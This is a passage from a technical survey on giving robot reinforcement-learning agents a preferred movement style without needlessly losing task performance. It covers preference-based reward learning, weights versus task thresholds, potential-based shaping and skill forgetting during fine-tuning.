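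Style can also affect judgements that are meant to be about the task. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total task reward shown above it for reference. In one kind of pair, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. When raters are judging style, hiding the task reward is safer, since an unsure rater may pick the larger number.

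The instructions to raters become part of the reward. For the four-legged Ant, Christiano and colleagues told raters to put standing upright first and use speed to break ties. Robots trained on these human answers did significantly better at the task than robots trained on answers computed from the true reward, apparently because the advice about standing upright helped them learn. A careless instruction would have entered the reward in the same way, so raters of style need to know which quality to judge, what to ignore and when to call a tie.

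### Who should judge, and how often

Many experiments use synthetic labels, where a program picks the clip with the higher true reward. These labels are cheap and consistent, but they require a formula for the quality being judged, and an engineer who had one would not need comparisons. For style, they are mainly useful for testing the learning algorithm, and they can overstate how well it will work with people. On the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, except on Ant, where human labels did better.

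Wrong labels can greatly reduce an agent's performance. When Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the synthetic labels at random, an agent trained with MRN, a standard algorithm, succeeded at pressing a button in only 16.0% of attempts. With 15% reversed, the success rate was 2.3%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. The test is severe because easy comparisons were reversed as often as hard ones, whereas people probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

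Some disagreement comes from differences in taste. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, point out that raters often use different criteria, and that the same rater may judge the same pair differently on another day. They expect judgements of smoothness and efficiency to vary more between people than judgements of whether the robot finished its task. Their reward model therefore combines four sub-models, using weights that depend on the clip. It had the best average results in all three groups of tasks, although no method won on every task. But the weights don't depend on the rater, so the model still gives each clip a single score. If one buyer likes a springy gait and another dislikes it, they need separate reward models.

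Language models can also judge pairs, at much lower cost than people. Yuan and colleagues warn that the models' judgements may follow criteria that differ from what people want and may change with the wording of the prompt. An engineer can check such a judge the same way as a written term, by comparing its choices with people's on a sample of pairs.

The number of human comparisons has ranged from a few hundred to several thousand:

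| Behaviour | Comparisons | Who judged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 400 | Five volunteers | Cao and colleagues |
| Standard simulated robot tasks | 700 | Mostly contractors | Christiano and colleagues |
| Moving on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Christiano and colleagues |
| Backflip | 900 | The researchers | Christiano and colleagues |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | The researchers | Christiano and colleagues |
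| Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | Christiano and colleagues |

Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, so 1,000 comparisons take roughly an hour. These agents had to learn a whole behaviour from the comparisons. A style reward may need fewer, because it only has to separate better and worse ways of doing a task that the agent has already mastered. Marta and colleagues used 200 to 400 for their drawer-closing robot. An engineer can set some comparisons aside, measure how often the reward model predicts them correctly, and stop collecting when more comparisons no longer improve its accuracy.

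### What a better style is worth

Matching clips on task return keeps success out of the style reward, but it also removes any information about how people trade style against success. The fitted reward can rank two gaits, but it cannot determine how much speed the better gait is worth. Suppose that people prefer the clip with the higher S + cT, where S is the style score, T is the task return and c is the importance of the task. If both clips have the same task return, cT cancels, so every value of c predicts the same answers, however many pairs people judge.

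The size of the style score reflects how consistently people choose, not how much they care, so it does not provide this information either. If 95% of raters prefer a gait without a faint click, the model gives the quieter gait a lead of about 3. If only 73% choose the steadier of two other gaits because the unsteadiness is slight, the steadier one gets a lead of about 1. Yet the buyer may not mind the click and may be willing to give up a lot of speed for steadiness. If all raters agree, the best-fitting difference in scores has no upper limit, and its final size depends on how strongly the training method discourages large scores.

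Christiano and colleagues treated the scale of the learned reward as arbitrary, and rescaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. This was harmless because the agent had no other reward, and multiplying a sole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. When an engineer adds the learned reward to a task reward, however, its scale affects how much task return the agent will give up for style. Suppose one policy has a task return of 100 and a style score of 2, and another has a task return of 90 and a style score of 5. The first has the higher total if style has a weight of 1 (102 to 95), but the second does if the weight is 5 (115 to 110). Both weights fit every matched comparison equally well, so those comparisons can't show which weight to use.

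The comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the learned reward. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can greatly affect training if an episode ends when the robot falls. With an average style reward of −0.5 per step, a robot that walks for 1,000 steps gets a total of −500, while one that falls after ten steps gets −5. Unless the task reward outweighs this difference, falling early earns more reward than walking. Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem.

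To set the exchange rate, people have to judge pairs in which style and task performance conflict. An engineer could show them a smooth robot and a faster, rougher one, with the speed or completion time written beside each clip, and ask which they would rather have. With ΔT and ΔS as the differences in task return and style score, the model to fit is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\,\Delta T+\beta\,\Delta S)}}$$

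and β/α is the task return that people will give up for one unit of style. In the example above, if people divide evenly between the two policies, then a gain of 3 in style is worth a loss of 10 in task return, and the rate is about 3.3. This rate holds only near the losses that people actually judged, because someone who accepts a 10% loss of speed for a nicer gait may refuse 30% at any price. The judges should also be the people who will bear the loss. A contractor who watches clips for an hour has no reason to care about a slower robot.

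Setting a threshold for task performance removes the need to choose an exchange rate between style reward and task reward, because multiplying the style reward by 2 or 10 does not change which policy has the best style among those that meet the threshold.

### Learning only the missing part

An engineer who already has a useful reward doesn't need to relearn it from comparisons. Cao and colleagues keep the known reward r₀ fixed and train a network to supply a correction r′:

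$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

The sum of the known reward and the correction goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, but training changes only the correction. The network that produces the correction also receives the known reward as an input, and its output stays between −1 and 1. Cao and colleagues rescale the known reward where necessary so that it isn't too large relative to the correction. *FLoRA* and *MEReQ* also learn only what an existing reward lacks.

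An alternative is to fine-tune all of an existing reward model on comparisons. Cao and colleagues tried this with a reward learned from demonstrations of a robot pressing a button. Robots trained on the fine-tuned reward levelled off at 20% success, while those trained on the same reward with a separate correction reached 100%. When the team switched the model from its original loss to the comparison loss, its gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the network, fell almost to zero, and the model stopped learning. They attribute this to the two losses producing gradients of different size and direction. This explanation may well be right, but a change of direction alone doesn't explain why the gradient shrank so much, and they measured the gradient on only one task.

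Starting from a known reward also reduced the number of comparisons needed. PEBBLE, a common algorithm that learns the whole reward from comparisons, fell below 60% success when it received only 5 comparisons at a time instead of 50. With a correction to a reward written by hand or by the language model GPT-5, success stayed at 85% or more. The correction was also less sensitive to wrong labels. When the program reversed 10% of the labels, robots with a hand-written starting reward succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for MRN. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube and bring it to a target, policies trained in simulation for 800,000 steps succeeded 95% of the time with the correction, compared with 0% without it.

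These are strong results for learning a task, but only indirect evidence about style. Cao and colleagues measured task success or task return, and nearly all their labels came from a program with access to the complete true reward. They present it as an advantage that their method needs no hand-tuned weight between the known reward and the preferences. Their experiments didn't need one because each label compared clips by total reward, which already included the right trade-off between its parts. Matched style comparisons don't contain this information. If the known reward is the task reward, it cancels in a matched pair, so the answers don't determine how large the correction should be relative to it.

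Keeping the task reward fixed also does not ensure that the agent follows it. In another test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it favoured moving away from the goal. The learned correction soon outweighed this reward, and the robot still learned to press the button every time. This helps when the hand-written reward is wrong, but a correction learned from misleading comparisons can outweigh a good task reward in the same way, so the engineer still needs a threshold.

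### When people can name the quality

Choosing between clips is a slow way to ask for a change that a person can put into words. Someone who wants a household robot to walk more softly at night knows which way its behaviour should change, even if they can't write a formula for softness. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) built a method for such requests in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*.

The developer first ranks clips by each named quality, such as softness or step size. A network fitted with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula then gives every clip a score for each quality. The method uses these scores to train a reward that accepts target scores as inputs and favours behaviour close to them. This needs no further human labels, because the first network can calculate which of two clips is closer to a target. To find the target a user wants for a quality, the method starts in the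 middle of the known range. The user watches the agent and asks for more or less of the quality, and the method halves the remaining range after each answer.

The tests used four simulated agents, each with 20 target behaviours and two or more qualities. For a walking robot, the best version of the method reached every target after an average of 3.75 corrections. Ordinary learning from comparisons also reached every target but needed an average of 84.6 answers. For a simulated snake with three qualities, the method had a success rate of 85%, compared with 5% for ordinary learning from comparisons. The counts of corrections and answers leave out the preparation, which took about 200 labelled clips for two qualities. The developer does that work once for all users, so the method makes most sense for a product with many buyers.

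The evidence comes entirely from simulated users and synthetic clips. For softness, a program used a written formula to measure how fast the robot moved and how fast its feet landed, but real users can't supply such a formula. The method also did worse near the extremes. In one case, the user asked for longer steps and the method raised the target score, but the step length did not change and the search got stuck. Someone also has to name the quality first. Guan and colleagues tried to discover qualities automatically from unlabelled clips, but the technique they used grouped similar movements without putting them in any meaningful order.

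Target scores don't specify how much task performance to give up for style either. However, a user can raise the target softness one step at a time, watch the robot slow down, and stop raising it when the loss of speed becomes too great. This may be easier than choosing a weight beforehand.

### Learning from recorded movement

If recordings of the style already exist, nobody has to compare anything. Escontrela and colleagues took the method for their dog-like robot from Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, who used it to animate simulated characters. A network called a discriminator looks at two successive poses and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the character. The style reward is

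$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\left[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

where D is the discriminator's output. Movement that the discriminator takes for a recording earns 1, movement it is unsure about (D = 0) earns 0.75, and movement it confidently recognises as the character's own earns 0. The discriminator and the character train together, so the discriminator keeps looking for whatever differences remain.

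The recordings don't need to be labeled or show the task. Given separate clips of people walking and people punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. A zombie walk needed a single 18.3-second clip, while the largest collection had 56 clips of eight people and lasted a little over seven minutes. But the recorded body has to resemble the agent's, and the discriminator has to receive the right measurements. If its inputs left out joint and body speeds, a character meant to learn to roll could end up holding a fixed pose on the ground.

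The choice of recordings can limit task performance. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to move at commanded speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second and scored its task return from 0 to 1. It scored 0.90 with varied recordings of walking, jogging and running, and 0.63 with running alone. With walking alone it scored 0.46, because the character never ran. Much of that loss is necessary if the customer wants a robot that always walks, but it is avoidable if they only want the robot to move like a person, since the character trained on varied recordings also did. A large drop in task return is therefore a reason to check whether the recordings cover everything the task demands.

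Adding recordings is not always enough, because Peng and colleagues found that a character given a large, varied collection tends to copy only a few of the movements and ignore others that would suit the task better. Like learning from comparisons, the method also leaves the engineer to decide how much weight to give style relative to the task. Peng and colleagues weighted the two equally, at 0.5 each, whenever a character had a task to perform. On several tasks, these characters performed about as well as characters trained without any recordings, but equal weights may not suit another robot or task.

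## How much task performance a style has to cost

How well a given weight works depends on what the robot can do. In an invented example, a delivery robot has only four possible behaviours. It earns task return for parcels that arrive on time, up to a maximum of 100, and a style score from 0 to 1 for how smoothly it moves.

| Behaviour | Task return | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| A: fast and jerky | 100 | 0.2 |
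| B: equally fast, steadier | 100 | 0.5 |
| C: slightly slower, smooth | 96 | 0.8 |
| D: very smooth, too slow for many deliveries | 60 | 1.0 |

A and B are both reward-optimal. Training on the task reward alone doesn't favor either, and here it happened to produce A, so A is the baseline. Moving from A to B loses no task return. Moving from B to C loses 4 points and gains 0.3 in style. Moving from C to D loses another 36 points and gains only 0.2, and most customers would consider the resulting robot broken.

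### The frontier of best trade-offs

A policy is on the frontier if no other policy is at least as good on both scores and better on one of them. B, C and D are on the frontier, but A is not because B has the same task return and a higher style score.

The frontier gives an exact meaning to the necessary cost of a style. Write J* for the highest possible task return and s for the degree of style that people want. The necessary cost is then

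$$N(s)=J^{*}-\max_{\pi:\;J_{\text{style}}(\pi)\,\ge\, s} J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$$

The second term is the best task return among all policies with a style score at least as high as the one wanted. For the delivery robot, N(0.5) is 0, N(0.8) is 4 and N(1.0) is 40. Suppose fine-tuning produces a policy with a style score of 0.8 and a task return of 80, a loss of 20 points. C has the same style score and a return of 96, so 4 of those points were necessary to lose and the other 16 were avoidable.

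How much of D's 40-point loss is necessary depends on the style score the customer wants. If the customer wants 1.0, the whole loss is necessary. If 0.8 would have been enough, only 4 points are necessary and the other 36 are avoidable, even if the training algorithm did exactly what the engineer specified.

Nobody has such a table for a real robot, because engineers know only the policies that training has found so far. If one of those policies has the wanted style, the style requires losing no more return than that policy loses, and training may later find a policy that loses less. Before anyone finds C, for example, the policy with a return of 80 shows only that a smoothness of 0.8 requires losing at most 20 points.

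### Choosing with a weight

Suppose the engineer maximises a weighted sum, with the task return divided by 100 to put both scores on a similar scale:

$$\frac{\text{task return}}{100}+w\times\text{style score}$$

B and C tie when the 0.04 lost on the task equals the 0.3w gained in style, at w = 0.133. C and D tie when the 0.36 lost on the task equals the 0.2w gained in style, at w = 1.8. So for positive weights, B scores highest below 0.133, C between 0.133 and 1.8, and D above 1.8, while A never scores highest.

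Raising the weight slightly past 1.8 lowers task performance by 36 points, because D then scores higher than C. At 1.79, C scores 2.392 and D scores 2.390. At 1.81, C scores 2.408 and D scores 2.410. Between 0.2 and 1.7, the weight has no effect, so an engineer who tries 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 gets the same robot each time and may conclude that the weight hardly matters.

The robot's choice can also change while the weight stays the same, because the scale of a learned style reward is arbitrary. With a weight of 1.7, the robot chooses C. If a retrained reward model gives scores 10% larger, the effect is the same as a weight of 1.87, and the robot chooses D.

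The right weight also changes with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk at commanded speeds on several kinds of terrain, using recordings of walking on flat ground as the style. With half the total weight on style, the robot imitated the recordings closely but failed on stairs and stepping stones. This is consistent with the style reducing task performance more on such terrain, because a robot that walks up stairs as if the ground were flat will trip. With a style weight of 0.2, the robot avoided that failure but imitated the recordings less well than it did with their own method, which adjusts the weight during training to keep the task return above a threshold.

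### Choosing with a threshold

A task threshold of 95 rules out D, and C has the best style of the remaining three. Rescaling the style reward doesn't change this choice, and neither does lowering the threshold to 90 if the robot has to pick one behaviour and keep to it.

Thresholds can cause jumps too. Raising this one from 96 to 97 rules out C, and the style score drops from 0.8 to 0.5. But the task return stays at or above the level the engineer agreed to. With a weight, the task return can jump, and nobody has agreed to any limit on it.

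There is a complication, because the task return is an average over episodes. A robot that may choose at random can behave like C on most runs and like D on a few. If it chooses D with probability p, it just meets the threshold when

$$96(1-p)+60p=95$$

which gives p = 1/36. The average style score rises from 0.800 to about 0.806, and once in every 36 runs the robot crawls along and misses many of its deliveries. By the formula, this is the best policy. In practice, few customers would accept an occasional collapse for a gain in smoothness too small to notice. To prevent it, the engineer can require a minimum return on nearly every run as well as on average.

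Random choice also fills in the frontier with straight lines between B and C and between C and D. A full unit of style would lower task performance by 13.3 points along the first line and by 180 along the second. These are the two critical weights, 0.133 and 1.8, multiplied by 100. At a weight of exactly 1.8, C, D and every mixture of the two have the same total of 2.4, so training doesn't favor the mixture that meets the threshold. At any other weight, either C or D has a higher total than the mixture.

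Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that this is a general problem. The best policy under a threshold may have to choose actions at random, but a single reward always has a best policy that doesn't, so training on a weighted sum may not produce the right policy even with the ideal weight. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves the broader claim that some natural tasks with several objectives can't be expressed as any single Markov reward.

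Szepesvári's example shows another effect of averaging, which is that the best action in a state can depend on how often episodes start in other states. This never happens with a single reward. In the example, an agent starts in either a left or a right state. From the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. From the right, it earns +1 on both. Later steps are ignored for simplicity. If half of the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move right, because the +1 from each right start offsets the −1 from each left start. If three quarters start on the left, it has to stay there two times out of three to keep the second reward's average at zero.

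A robot tested mostly on flat floors can likewise fall often on stairs and still meet an average threshold. Separate thresholds for floors and stairs prevent this but make the problem harder. Szepesvári proves that deciding whether any policy without random choices can meet several thresholds at once is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A single threshold is easier to check, because the engineer can train for the task alone and see whether the agent reaches it.

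### Shaping rewards, which cannot buy style

An extra reward that could never harm the task would seem ideal for style, and such rewards do exist. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

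where γ is the discount factor. Over a long episode, these rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first remains. (If episodes can end early, the final state needs a potential of zero.) The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the remaining term is the same on average for every policy and doesn't change how the policies rank.

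For example, an engineer who wants a robot to stand tall could give the upright position a potential of 10 and the crouched position 0. If γ is 0.9, a crouching robot that stands up receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. It then receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each step it stays upright. After discounting, these later penalties add up to −9, so the total is zero, the same as for a robot that never stands up.

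Other kinds of extra reward can have unwanted effects. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), include a well-known case of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles near its starting point. This can happen when an agent is rewarded for approaching a goal but not penalised equally for moving away, because each circle then adds to its total reward. With a potential-based reward, the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way towards the goal. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that carelessly designed rewards can conflict with the behaviour engineers want from a robot.

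Shaping protects task performance because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but for the same reason it can't make the agent prefer one style over another. If the delivery robot's starting state has a potential of 5, all four returns fall by 5, to 95, 95, 91 and 55. C is still 4 points behind B, and multiplying the potential by 100 wouldn't change that. Shaping also can't make the robot prefer B to A, which has the same return, because that would require removing A from the set of optimal policies.

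Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy in some environment, unless the engineer knows more about that environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the original proof needs an assumption about which transitions between states are possible, and that later work weakened this assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward that keep the same optimal policies. The converse means that no reward term can both favour a style and be safe for the task in every environment.

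Shaping can still speed up learning because the stand-up bonus arrives at once, while the penalties that cancel it come later. This gives the agent an early hint about what to try. According to *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that an agent gets the same advantages if it starts with the potentials added to its estimates of how good each action is.

This makes one proposal for adding style hard to interpret. Aytemiz and colleagues introduced a style reward using potential-based shaping, which they say makes the resulting behaviour much easier to reach without changing it. They don't give the formula. If they added shaping on top of the task reward and an ordinary style reward, it could help the agent learn whatever behaviour that sum favours, including C. If they turned the style reward itself into a difference of potentials, a fully trained agent would have no more reason to move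 smoothly than before, and any style it showed would come from stopping training early. The first reading seems more likely because they also adjust the ratio of style reward to task reward, which would be pointless under the second.

An engineer who wants only the improvement from A to B, which loses no task return, could rank policies by return first and use style to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava et al., 2025) studies these rankings, called lexicographic, and shows that the best policies under them keep many useful properties of policies trained on a single reward, unlike policies under a threshold. But a lexicographic ranking allows no loss of return in exchange for style, so a perfectly smooth robot with a return of 99.99 would rank below B. Measured returns also rarely tie exactly, because each is an average over a limited number of runs. The engineer therefore still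 has to set a threshold for how close two returns must be to count as equal.

### How much behaviour can vary at a small loss

The first small amount of style should lower the task return very little, because the return is nearly flat around its maximum, like the top of a smooth hill. If training has tuned some setting of a policy to its best value, shifting it by a small amount ε lowers the return roughly in proportion to ε², while the style can improve in proportion to ε. If adding 0.1 of style lowers the return by 1 point, adding 0.2 instead lowers it by about 4 points, and adding 0.3 by about 9. The argument fails if the return drops suddenly, for instance if a robot is already running as fast as it can without falling.

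Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, tested how much behaviour can vary near the best task return. They train several policies together. The first policy, π₁, receives only the task reward. The others try to be as different from one another as possible, but each has to keep at least a fraction α of the first one's return:

$$\max\;\tfrac12\sum_i \min_{j\neq i}\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi_i)\ge\alpha\,J_{\text{task}}(\pi_1)$$

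Here ψ_i is a list of averages describing policy i's behavior, such as its average joint positions and speeds. The formula compares each policy with the other policy most similar to it, so a set of near-copies gets a low score. If a style reward is a weighted sum of the same measurements, policies that are far apart on them can also differ greatly in that style.

With α at 0.9 and ten policies, a simulated two-legged walker whose only task was standing learned many ways to do it. It stood on both legs or on one, lifted the free leg forwards or backwards, spread its legs, or stamped. With the same setting, the walker also learned different ways of walking, and a simulated dog learned different ways of standing and walking.

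The team then altered the simulated bodies and physics, for instance by switching off two joints at intervals. They gave each of the ten policies ten trial runs and kept the best policy. After small changes, it did as well as a single policy trained only on the task. After large changes, it scored 1.5 to 2 times as high. The best of ten policies trained only on the task did about as well as a single one, so having ten attempts doesn't explain the advantage. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that task training had found the same behaviour ten times. If so, a jerky baseline is weak evidence that the task requires jerkiness, since training may keep finding the same one of many solutions.

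It also means a policy can move far from the baseline with little loss of task performance. A common way to protect a trained policy is to penalize its KL divergence from the baseline. This limits how far the policy moves, so it could block changes that wouldn't reduce task performance.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried fixed weights in place of the threshold. As they changed the weight, the standing policies jumped from very diverse but poor at standing to good at standing but all alike, with little in between. Changing α instead gave a smooth range of trade-offs. Another method, SMERL, adds a diversity bonus with a fixed weight whenever a policy meets the threshold. With careful tuning, it found sets of policies about as good as theirs, but the weight that worked for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of any other size.

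These results are limited evidence about style. Standing is undemanding and leaves most of the body free, while a racing car near its best lap time has much less room to vary. An α of 0.9 permits a loss of 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety a loss of 1% would allow. A lower α didn't always give more variety. For the walking task, Zahavy and colleagues suggest that half-walking is less stable than walking, so different ways of half-walking are harder to find. Nobody asked people whether they liked any of the ten ways of standing, so the variety isn't evidence of better style.

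Wen and colleagues trained ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands while imitating recordings of trotting, a style that people had chosen. In simulation, its task reward was close to that of a robot trained on the task alone. On the real robot, the average time that a foot spent in the air rose from 0.28 to 0.37 seconds per step, a clear change of gait. Mechanical work fell from 1,337 to 1,143 joules per episode, but the standard deviations were 515 and 450, so the drop could be due to chance. This trot seems to require little loss of task performance, at least for walking forwards on flat ground.

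A set of policies like DOMiNO's could also give raters the varied clips they need, all with similar task returns. One of the ten policies may already have the style people want.

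## How fine-tuning loses more than it has to

Fine-tuning an agent to adopt a style can lower its task return by 20 points when a drop of only 4 was necessary. The learned reward may lose its information about the task or stop matching people's judgement as training continues. Training can also erase skills that the agent no longer practises, or change the reward so abruptly that the agent loses its old behaviour before it learns the new one. Each of these faults has its own remedy, but the task return alone doesn't distinguish the loss they cause from the necessary drop.

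### When the reward model loses the task

If one learned model scores both the task and the style, teaching it the style can damage its task scores. This happened with Marta and colleagues' drawer-closing robot, whose reward model they had trained on 5,000 comparisons about the original task before adding a few hundred about style. Plain fine-tuning changes every weight in the network to fit the new comparisons, with no penalty for changing the scores of behaviour they don't show. Marta and colleagues call the resulting damage catastrophic reward forgetting.

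Their own method, FLoRA, adds its correction layer by layer. If a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a frozen weight matrix W₀, the corrected layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Training changes only the matrices A and B. The rank r sets how narrow these matrices are, and α sets the strength of the correction. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 original weights, while a correction of rank 16 has 8,192. B starts at zero, so at first the model gives the same scores as before. The correction applies to every input, so scores can still become wrong even though W₀ is frozen. But training fewer parameters makes the model less likely to overfit a few hundred comparisons.

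In the simulated tests, each robot's policy learned from scratch on the adapted reward model. The results therefore show the effect of a damaged reward without any forgetting by the policy. Marta and colleagues tried six tasks with two numbers of comparisons each. These are half of the twelve results, each an average of five training runs:

| Task | Comparisons | Task return, FLoRA | Task return, plain fine-tuning | Style return, FLoRA | Style return, plain fine-tuning |
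|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Close drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.87 | −10.65 |
| Press button | 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Press button behind wall | 400 | 1,645 | 727 | −13.40 | −4.87 |
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Cheetah | 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |

FLoRA had a higher average task return than plain fine-tuning in all twelve cases. In eight of them it also had the better style, so at least part of plain fine-tuning's loss in task return was avoidable there. In the other four, all in the table, plain fine-tuning gained more style and lost more task return, which could be a different trade-off between the two.

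The tables don't include the return of a robot trained on the original reward model alone, so they show that one method lost more than another, but not how much either lost compared with the unadapted robot. The comparisons came from a program that added the task and style rewards together, so they contained some information about the task, although the program made errors about 10% of the time. Comparisons between clips with matched task returns contain almost none. They are suitable for training a separate style reward, but fine-tuning a combined reward model on them could make it lose even more of the task.

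Marta and colleagues then tested Spot, a real four-legged robot, after using 100 comparisons to train it in simulation to follow a person on the right. They compared FLoRA with plain fine-tuning and with SURF, which creates extra training data by cropping clips and labelling pairs on which the reward model is already confident. They ran each method 20 times.

| Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Plain fine-tuning |
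|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near-collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average closest distance to the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF succeeded in two more runs than FLoRA, which is too small a difference to mean much, but it triggered the robot's collision avoidance in eight runs, compared with two for FLoRA. Plain fine-tuning succeeded in only 10% of runs, far less often than FLoRA, but the two came almost equally close to the goal on average. A run counted as a success if the robot got within half a metre of the goal, so the plainly fine-tuned robot probably often stopped just outside that limit. The goal was a position relative to the person, so the success rate may partly measure the style.

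The result was clearer on a real robot arm, which was meant to close a drawer slowly. Over six runs per method, the arm pushed the drawer an average of 2.58 centimetres with FLoRA, 1.40 with SURF and 0.05 with plain fine-tuning. No method closed the drawer fully, which Marta and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulated and real springs.

An engineer can check for reward forgetting before training any policy by scoring old clips of successes and failures with the new reward model. If failures now score as well as successes, the model no longer rewards the task. One remedy is to freeze the original reward model and add a small correction, and another is to use the separate correction network of Cao and colleagues. If a program computes the task reward, the engineer can keep that reward outside the learned model so that training on comparisons can't change it.

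### Situations the agent stops meeting

A policy can also lose skills when its reward is perfectly accurate. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) explain that a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so learning in one changes the agent's actions in others, and the agent can repair the damage only in situations it still meets.

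Their simplest example is an agent that walks right from its home to fetch an apple and then walks left to bring it back. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and its probability of moving right is

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,o+b)}}$$

where o is the observation and w and b are the two numbers that it learns. The agent has already learned the return trip and now has to learn the whole task. Suppose that c is small, w is 0 and b is −3, so the agent moves right only 5% of the time on either trip. To learn the outward trip, it mainly raises b, because a small c means that changes in w have little effect. Once b reaches 3, the agent moves right 95% of the time on both trips. It reaches the apple but can no longer bring it home.

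Now suppose that c is 1, w is −3 and b is 0. This agent also moves right 5% of the time on the return trip, but on the outward trip it moves right 95% of the time and has almost nothing to learn. Only one of the two agents loses the skill, even though they behave identically on the return trip, so testing a baseline can't show how easily it will forget. In the experiments, forgetting got worse when c was smaller and when the apple was further away, since a distant apple gave the agent fewer chances to practise the return.

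Fine-tuning for style can produce the same pattern. For example, a robot might have to cross a flat yard and then climb stairs. If its new gait is slow at first, most training episodes end in the yard, and the robot gets worse at climbing stairs for lack of practice. Wołczyk and colleagues note that even slight changes in the reward often cause this problem.

Wołczyk and colleagues ran their largest test on NetHack, a game in which the player explores randomly generated dungeons. They started with a policy that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the game well, but the policy rarely got beyond the first level. They then trained it using the game score as the reward.

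| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Training from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the score it was meant to raise and did slightly worse than training from scratch. The loss can't have been necessary, because the starting policy already scored eight times as high on the same reward.

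The three more successful methods each add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{elastic weight consolidation:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2\\
\text{behavioural cloning:}\quad & \mathbb E_{s\sim\text{stored states}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s))\big]\\
\text{kickstarting:}\quad & \mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s))\big]
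\end{aligned}$$

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the network's weights θ, with a larger factor F for weights that matter more to the old behaviour. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting instead penalise changes in the actions, using the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Behavioural cloning applies this penalty in stored situations, and kickstarting applies it in the situations the new policy currently reaches.

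This difference matters for rare skills. NetHack has a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban deep in the dungeon, which brings no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. Agents trained with kickstarting struggled to stay good at Sokoban because they didn't reach it early in training, while agents trained with behavioural cloning kept practising it from stored games. Kickstarting still had the higher overall score, perhaps partly because its penalty faded during training and left the agent freer to improve. Wołczyk and colleagues also turned off a bonus for random actions whenever they used one of these penalties, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference from plain fine-tuning.

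Behavioural cloning did best when a simulated robot arm had to complete four jobs in a row. The starting policy could do the last two, removing a bolt and pushing an object around a wall, but not the first two. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, its success rate at the last job had fallen to zero, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. With behavioural cloning, the arm learned to complete all four jobs in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory, which keeps old experience in the training data, came second. Kickstarting failed here because it also made the arm copy the starting policy during the first two jobs, where that policy was useless.

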